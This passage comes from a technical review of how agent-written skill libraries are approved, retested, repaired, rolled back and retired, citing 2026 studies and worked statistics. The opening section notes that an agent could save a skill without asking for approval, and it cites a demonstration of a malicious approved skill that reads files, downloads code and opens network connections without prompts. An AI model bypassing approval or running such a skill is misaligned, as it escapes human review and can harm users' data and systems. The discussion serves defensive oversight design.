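AgentClick connects to the agent through its own skills, which contain instructions for submitting a proposal and waiting for the answer. This makes it easy to add to existing agents, but the review depends on the agent following those instructions. An agent that overlooked them could save a skill without asking. A hook is more reliable because Claude Code can run one just before any tool call and, as Destefanis explains, the hook can block the action. It could block changes to the skill folder until a person approves them.

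Neither arrangement ensures that the person reads the skill. Zhuang and colleagues demonstrated AgentClick with three walkthroughs (a plan for training a model, an email rewrite and a review from a phone) and did not run a controlled user study. There seems to be no published measurement of how often people read agent-written skills before approving them. A careless approval can also have lasting effects. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a demonstration in which a skill, once approved, could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts.

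Some indirect evidence suggests that human judgement has limits. Yang and colleagues checked by hand the labels of 157 public skills that the earlier study had confirmed as malicious, and agreed with only 95. They put the other 62 into different categories, partly because their definition required evidence of bad intent. So even experts with time to read can disagree about the same files. For part of Sanko and Tian's data, a model proposed the labels and a person reviewed them, changing 8.4 per cent in one set and 4.0 per cent in another. Sanko and Tian declined to treat this as evidence that the labels were reliable, because seeing a proposal can influence the reviewer. An agent's own summary of a skill can similarly influence someone who reads it before approving the skill.

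A team could measure how well its reviewers find faults by putting known faults into copies of ordinary skills and sending the copies through the review queue, with a safeguard that keeps them out of the library. If reviewers caught the faults in 12 of 20 skills, the estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Scanning the same 20 skills would show which faults the scanners catch that reviewers miss.

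## Retesting, repairing and removing stored skills

A skill that passed its admission check can start to fail months later even if nobody has edited it. The monthly-expenses skill from the recall example, which adds up the amounts on a user's invoices, could go wrong in any of these ways:

- **The interface changes.** The accounting service that supplies the invoices starts to report amounts in cents instead of euros, so the total is a hundred times too large.
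- **The model changes.** The instructions tell the agent to leave out duplicates. The old model dropped invoices with the same number, but the new one also drops invoices with the same amount, and one of two identical train tickets disappears.
- **A dependency changes.** Someone revises parse-amount so that it returns refunds as negative numbers. Monthly-expenses already subtracts refunds, and subtracting a negative number adds it.
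- **The conditions change.** The user starts buying from a Japanese supplier, and the skill adds yen to euros.

None of these would cause an error message. Zhou and colleagues warn that outdated dependencies can break useful skills, but they don't measure how often this happens.

Some evidence suggests that a skill library's usefulness depends on the agents using it. *SkillMAS* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that develops a skill library and a team of specialised agents together. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands, the starting library and team completed 102 of 134 tasks, and the final library and team completed 126. The final library with the starting team completed only 92, so the same skills were much less useful to a team that had not developed alongside them.

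A change of model can have a similar effect. In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models access to the same 10,000 open-source skills on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Accuracy rose from 51.1 to 54.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 51.7 to 55.7 for GPT-5.4 mini, but fell from 79.8 to 78.1 for GPT-5.5. Although the overall fall is small enough to be chance, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the hardest tasks fell by ten percentage points. A library that helped an older model therefore needs retesting when a stronger one replaces it.

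A skill library needs maintenance for as long as agents use it. When a task fails, someone has to check whether a skill it used caused the failure and, if so, revise that skill. The new version and every skill that depends on it then need to be tested. If the tests pass, the harness can try the new version on a few tasks before using it for all of them, and restore the old version if results get worse.

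### Finding out what failed

A failed task doesn't establish that the skill is faulty. The agent may have loaded the wrong skill or ignored the right one, or an outside service may have been down. A few simple experiments can separate these causes:

1. Run the skill's script on its own with the saved input. If the output is wrong, the fault is in the script or something it depends on.
2. Repeat the task and call the skill by name. If the agent now succeeds consistently, the problem was probably retrieval.
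3. Compare the trajectory with the instructions. If the agent skipped a step, the step may be correct but unclear.
4. Repeat the task with the previous model or package version. If the failure disappears, the update probably caused it.

SkillsVote uses a model to split each trajectory into subtasks and decide whether each outcome came from the skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or the way the result was judged. Only successful subtasks with a reusable discovery can change the library, so a network failure doesn't lead to a pointless rewrite. But if an interface change breaks a skill, every subtask that uses it may fail, and then SkillsVote can't correct the skill until an agent finds a workaround.

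Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, distinguish wrong instructions from ones the agent didn't follow. In their system, SkillPlumber, a model reads the trajectory without knowing whether the task succeeded. It labels each instruction as followed, not followed, or not covered (the situation the instruction applies to never arose). Another model uses these labels to investigate the failure and revise the skill.

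In SkillPlumber's example, a skill tells the agent to settle a set of orders in US dollars. The agent sees that every order is in euros, decides that no conversion is needed and reports a total in euros. The instruction was correct, so SkillPlumber keeps it and adds that the agent must convert even when all orders share one currency.

Tan and colleagues started with skills that the models had written before attempting the tasks and allowed up to five revisions after a failure. With GPT-5.5, the number of tasks solved rose from 90 to 143 out of 207. Two other methods, SkillRevise and CoEvoSkills, reached 124 and 123.

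Each method stopped at the first success, which could have been luck. To check, Tan and colleagues ran the final skills three more times on the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed at first.

| Skill | Tasks apparently repaired | Average tasks passed in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unrevised | 0 | 7.0 |
| Revised by SkillRevise | 17 | 7.3 |
| Revised by CoEvoSkills | 17 | 13.0 |
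| Revised by SkillPlumber without labels | 19 | 17.0 |
| Revised by SkillPlumber | 24 | 22.0 |

When rerun without revision, the skills passed an average of seven of the 52 tasks they had all failed the first time. SkillRevise's 17 apparent repairs barely improved on that, so one successful rerun is poor evidence that a repair works. The labels seem to have helped SkillPlumber, but the 95 per cent interval for their contribution runs from 0.3 to 9.7 tasks.

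The skills were also partly specific to the model used to revise them. Opus 4.8 solved 17 of the 52 tasks with skills revised using GPT-5.5, and 26 with skills revised using Opus 4.8 itself. Because Tan and colleagues revised and scored each skill on the same task, the results don't show whether the repairs help on other tasks.

### Tracing a failure to part of a skill

In *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) adapt a method programmers use to find bugs. A line of code that runs in most failed tests and few successful ones is a good place to look. Their system, SkillMorph, compares the agent's actions instead, because an agent doesn't execute written instructions line by line.

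SkillMorph runs each task three times and has a model convert the trajectories into comparable lists of actions. It then gives each action a suspicion score:

score = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failed runs that include the action, p is the number of successful runs that include it, and F is the number of all failed runs. Suppose 6 of 15 runs fail:

| Action | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | Score |
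|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a second database connection | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Reads a file | 6 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Deletes a log | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |

Reading a file occurs in every failed run, but it scores lower than the second connection because it is also common in successful runs. Deleting a log occurs in only one run, which failed, but one case is weak evidence. SkillMorph also counts a run against an action that caused an error the agent later fixed, even though the task succeeded. It gives an action less weight if its failures have become rarer since the last revision.

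For the ten most suspicious actions, a model then looks through the skills the agent had consulted and selects the passages to change. One skill, mcp-builder, helps agents write servers that offer an application's functions as tools. On one task, the agent stored a document through one connection to a temporary database and searched for it through another, which couldn't access it. On a second task, the server kept running after its client had disconnected. The agent had read the same reference file before both mistakes, and the file had no rule about either. SkillMorph added the missing rules to that file and a test procedure to SKILL.md. On a third task, which SkillMorph had not used for the revision, the agent made both mistakes with the old skill and succeeded with the new one.

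The main test used 49 software engineering skills with ten tasks each. SkillMorph revised each skill using five of its tasks, and Ge and colleagues tested the revised skill on the other five. They then swapped the two groups of tasks and repeated the experiment. The success rate rose from 75.4 per cent with the original skills to 92.2 per cent with the revised ones. EvoSkill reached 80.4 per cent, and CAP-Evolve, the best of the four rival methods, reached 89.4 per cent.

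Revisions by SkillMorph and CAP-Evolve improved results on similar numbers of the 490 tasks (126 and 122), but SkillMorph's made results worse on only 9 tasks, compared with 36 for CAP-Evolve. When SkillMorph revised skills without first locating the relevant passages, its success rate fell to 87.4 per cent.

This is stronger evidence than success on the task that prompted the repair. However, the benchmark fixes each code repository at one version, so the skills were inadequate from the start rather than broken by an update. The method is also slow. A round took about 49 minutes per skill, so three rounds for 200 skills would take about 490 hours if run one after another. It makes more sense to use it on skills already suspected of being faulty.

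Ge and colleagues also used SkillMorph with a team that writes low-level code for AI chips, and the team accepted six of the changes SkillMorph proposed. On tasks that succeeded with both the old and new skills, average completion time fell from 124 to 73 minutes.

### Revising when a skill applies

A skill's procedure can be correct while its stated conditions of use are wrong. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing testable claims with each skill. Besides the skill's purpose, procedure and version, an entry can include a rubric that lists when the skill applies and what should happen if the agent follows it. For the monthly-expenses skill, the rubric might require all invoices to be in one currency and the total to equal the sum of the amounts.

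After a task, Skill-V scores the run against the rubrics of all applicable skills. A run passes if it meets at least 70 per cent of the criteria by weight and violates none of the mandatory ones. Skill-V then compares this verdict with the task's actual result. The rubric may be too loose if the run passed but the task failed, or too strict if the run didn't pass but the task succeeded. In either case, a model can propose a revision.

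Before accepting the revision, Skill-V applies the old and new rubrics to stored runs. The new rubric must not disagree with the actual results more often than the old one, reject a larger share of successful runs, or have lower balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful runs and on failed runs). Because this check uses only past runs, it can show that the new rubric classifies them better, but not how an agent will behave if the procedure has changed too.

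Ma and colleagues tested Skill-V while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Training without a skill library (GRPO) | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| SkillRL | 89.9 | 72.7 |
| Skill1 | 97.5 | 82.9 |
| Skill-V | 95.3 | 85.9 |

Skill-V ended with about 200 entries for ALFWorld, whereas Skill1's library reached its limit of 5,000. To separate the library's effect from that of training, Ma and colleagues changed only the trained model's skills. The model completed 78.6 per cent of ALFWorld tasks without skills, 89.0 with the starting library and 95.3 with the final one. The 6.3-point gain between the two libraries is the combined effect of additions and revisions.

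Without the check on stored runs, Skill-V accepted 46 revisions instead of 10, and success on ALFWorld was only 75.0 per cent. A version that added skills but never revised them reached 68.8 per cent, less than the 73.4 per cent with a fixed library. The model and the library developed together during training, so the quality of the revisions may not fully explain these large gaps.

Skill-V also succeeded more often when it checked whether a skill suited the task. When it selected skills only by similarity to the task, its success rate was 71.9 per cent. Checking the rubrics' conditions raised the rate to 89.1 per cent, and adding a model that rejected clearly unsuitable skills raised it to 95.3 per cent. In some cases, then, the right response to a failure is to stop offering the skill for that kind of task, without changing its procedure.

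### Protecting skills that work

Every edit to a skill can break something. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes PSN, a system that reduces this risk by editing reliable skills less often. Its skills are programs that call one another. When a task fails, a model follows the calls to find which programs contributed to the failure, and PSN doesn't edit any program that didn't run.

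PSN gives each skill a value V, its success rate minus a penalty for uncertainty that shrinks as the skill gains more runs. The chance that PSN edits a skill it holds responsible for a failure is

P = 0.9 × σ(5 × (0.6 − V)) + 0.1

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). This is the maturity gate.

| Value V | Chance of an edit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 26% |
| 1 | 21% |

The gate keeps one unlucky failure from causing a rewrite of a program that has worked a hundred times. But it also slows repairs when an outside change breaks such a program. With V close to 1, PSN would need about five failures on average before it attempted an edit, although V would gradually fall as the failures accumulated.

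PSN also reorganises its library, for example by merging duplicates or moving shared steps into a new skill. It then checks three recent tasks that involve the affected skills and reverses the change if the success rate has dropped by more than 20 per cent, so one additional failure is enough to reverse it.

This rule can catch a badly broken merge, but not one that makes the skills slightly less reliable. Suppose all three tasks succeeded before a merge, and the skills normally work 80 per cent of the time. A harmless merge then has a 49 per cent chance of causing at least one failure to be recorded and being reversed. For a merge that lowers the success rate to 70 per cent, the chance is 66 per cent. The rule works better for programs that nearly always give the same result.

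In Minecraft, using GPT-5-mini, PSN obtained diamond tools in all six runs, after 35 iterations on average. Voyager with the same model obtained them in two of six runs, after 99 iterations on average. PSN without its repair step failed in all three runs. Even with so few runs, this is good evidence that repair helped, since a split as extreme as six of six against none of three would occur by chance about once in 84 times. The comparison removes the whole repair step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the maturity gate.

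### How many runs a retest needs

A regression test has to distinguish a worse skill from an unlucky series of runs. Suppose the old version of a skill succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks, and the maintainer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 70 per cent, using a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The number of independent runs needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 290

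The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Halving the difference therefore makes the test about four times as large.

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 60% | 80 |
| 50% | 36 |

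Testing both versions for a fall to 70 per cent takes about 580 runs, 290 for each version. At 20,000 tokens per run, about the median for the finance tasks without skills, the test uses 11.6 million tokens. With only 20 runs per version, the maintainer would detect the fall roughly one time in ten. Running ten tasks 29 times each mostly measures performance on those ten, so it can't replace running 290 different tasks.

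Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number. If a task is so easy that both versions succeed, or so hard that both fail, it doesn't affect the comparison. Let b be the share of tasks on which only the old version succeeds and c the share on which only the new one does. The number of tasks needed is then about

n = 7.85 × (b + c − (b − c)<sup>2</sup>) / (b − c)<sup>2</sup>

| Only old version succeeds | Only new version succeeds | Tasks needed |
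|---|---|---|
| 24% | 14% | 290 |
| 15% | 5% | 150 |
| 12% | 2% | 100 |

The success rate falls from 80 to 70 per cent in every row. In the top row, the two versions' results are unrelated, so pairing does not reduce the number of runs needed. In the bottom row, the results usually agree, so 100 tasks are enough, which means 200 runs in total instead of 580. The reduction depends on how much tasks differ in difficulty, which the maintainer can estimate from a small trial.

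Unit tests take much less work for scripts that always give the same output for the same input, because one run is enough to show whether parse-amount turns "1.250,00" into 1250. A second test could check that monthly-expenses handles a refund correctly. After the change that made refunds negative, parse-amount would pass its own test but monthly-expenses would fail, so dependent skills need retesting too. The links in the provenance record show which skills these are.

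A unit test can also go out of date. Developers often save a service's response and use it in tests so that they don't have to contact the service each time. If the accounting service switches from euros to cents, the saved response will still be in euros and the test will still pass. A small daily test against the real service would catch the change.

Unit tests cover only the scripts, so a change of model still requires full runs. Testing 200 skills with 290 runs each would take 58,000 runs on the new model alone. Even if nothing had changed, about 10 of 200 tests at the 5 per cent significance level would show a difference by chance. A more practical plan is to run every unit test, test the library as a whole on paired tasks, and test individually only the skills that could do serious damage.

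### Staged release and rollback

A team can limit the damage from a bad revision by using the revised skill for only some tasks at first. Suppose an agent handles 100 suitable tasks a day. The harness uses the new version for ten of them and restores the old one if five or more fail. If the new version still succeeds 80 per cent of the time, this rule has a 3 per cent chance of rejecting it. The chance is only 15 per cent if the success rate has fallen to 70 per cent, but 83 per cent if it has fallen to 40 per cent.

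Staged release is therefore useful mainly against large failures. At ten tasks a day, collecting 290 results would take 29 days. The rule also works only if someone notices that a task has failed, and a slightly wrong expense total may look like a success. Staged release is common in ordinary software, but there appears to be no published experiment on it for agent-written skills.

Rollback works best when an edit caused the problem. If the accounting service has changed its units, the previous version of monthly-expenses will be wrong too, so the harness should stop offering the skill until someone has repaired it. After a merge, restoring one file may not be enough, because other skills may already call the merged version. PSN records the inverse of each reorganisation so that it can reverse the whole change.

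Restoring an earlier version of a skill does not undo what the faulty version did. Someone has to deal separately with any files it deleted or payments it sent.

### Removing skills

SkillMAS removes skills that are redundant or have little measured value. For each skill and type of task, it keeps a utility score Q. After a run with result R, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it updates the score:

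Q ← Q + (R − Q) / (1 + N)

N is the number of earlier results, so Q is the share of successes so far. A skill gets credit only if the agent called it or the trajectory matches its steps; appearing in a search is not enough. SkillMAS keeps new and heavily rewritten skills in a separate pool until it has enough evidence about them.

The final system completed 94.0 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks with 13 active skills, having started with five. Pan and colleagues don't test the system without pruning, so pruning may have helped, had no effect or reduced the gain.

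A skill's success rate can also be a misleading measure of its value. Suppose one skill lets an agent read damaged files 40 per cent of the time, when it could never read them otherwise. Another formats dates correctly 95 per cent of the time, but the agent does equally well without it. The file skill has the lower score, although it is the only one that improves the agent's results. Scoring each type of task separately helps only if damaged files count as their own type. Comparing runs with and without each skill, as SkillGen does, would show how much each one adds.

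Rarely used skills are at particular risk of being deleted while they are still needed. If an agent needs a skill for restoring backups about twice a year, at unpredictable times, the chance that it won't use the skill in any given 90 days is 61 per cent. A rule that deletes skills after 90 idle days would probably remove this one before it was needed. Tan and colleagues similarly say that a single instruction shouldn't be deleted just because the situation it covers didn't arise in a run.

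The description of an unused skill still takes up about 100 tokens per session, or 100,000 over 1,000 sessions. If an agent needs a simple converter only once in that time and could write it again with 20,000 tokens, deleting it would use fewer tokens than keeping it. Token use is a poor basis for deleting a backup skill, however, if an improvised attempt could overwrite the only good copy of the data.

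Archiving avoids most of this dilemma. The harness stops listing the skill but keeps its files, tests and history, so a user can bring it back. Before archiving a skill, the harness should check whether other skills call it, because a skill that agents never choose directly may still run every day. It should also record why the skill was removed, or an agent may later write the same faulty skill for the same task.

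### Skills as released software

*A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies manage skills as software products. Each skill would have an owner in the business and a versioned contract that states its goal, inputs, outputs, permitted effects and tests. The harness would admit only approved versions and check that the computing environment met their requirements.

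The contract for parse-amount could state that refunds are returned as positive numbers. Returning them as negative numbers would then be a contract change rather than just an internal repair. Monthly-expenses could stay on the old version until its owner had adapted and tested it.

The evidence for this architecture is narrow so far. Liu and colleagues built a small reference program for the part that controls access to data. The program matched its specification in all 1,024 combinations of a set of artificial faults and passed five lifecycle checks. They say that these results don't measure safety in real use. They also say they haven't tested their main hypothesis, that a company can change skills and computing capacity independently at an acceptable cost.

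Experiments with other systems back up some of the same ideas. Skill-V's results support using versioned criteria and a check before each revision, and SkillMorph's support testing repairs on tasks that weren't used to make them. Neither experiment involved a business owner or a staged release.

There is the least evidence on how to retire skills. A sensible procedure would mark a skill as deprecated, stop new tasks from choosing it, move the skills that call it to a replacement, and then archive it. The SkillWiki case study showed that software can carry out such steps, but it did not show how to decide which skills to retire.
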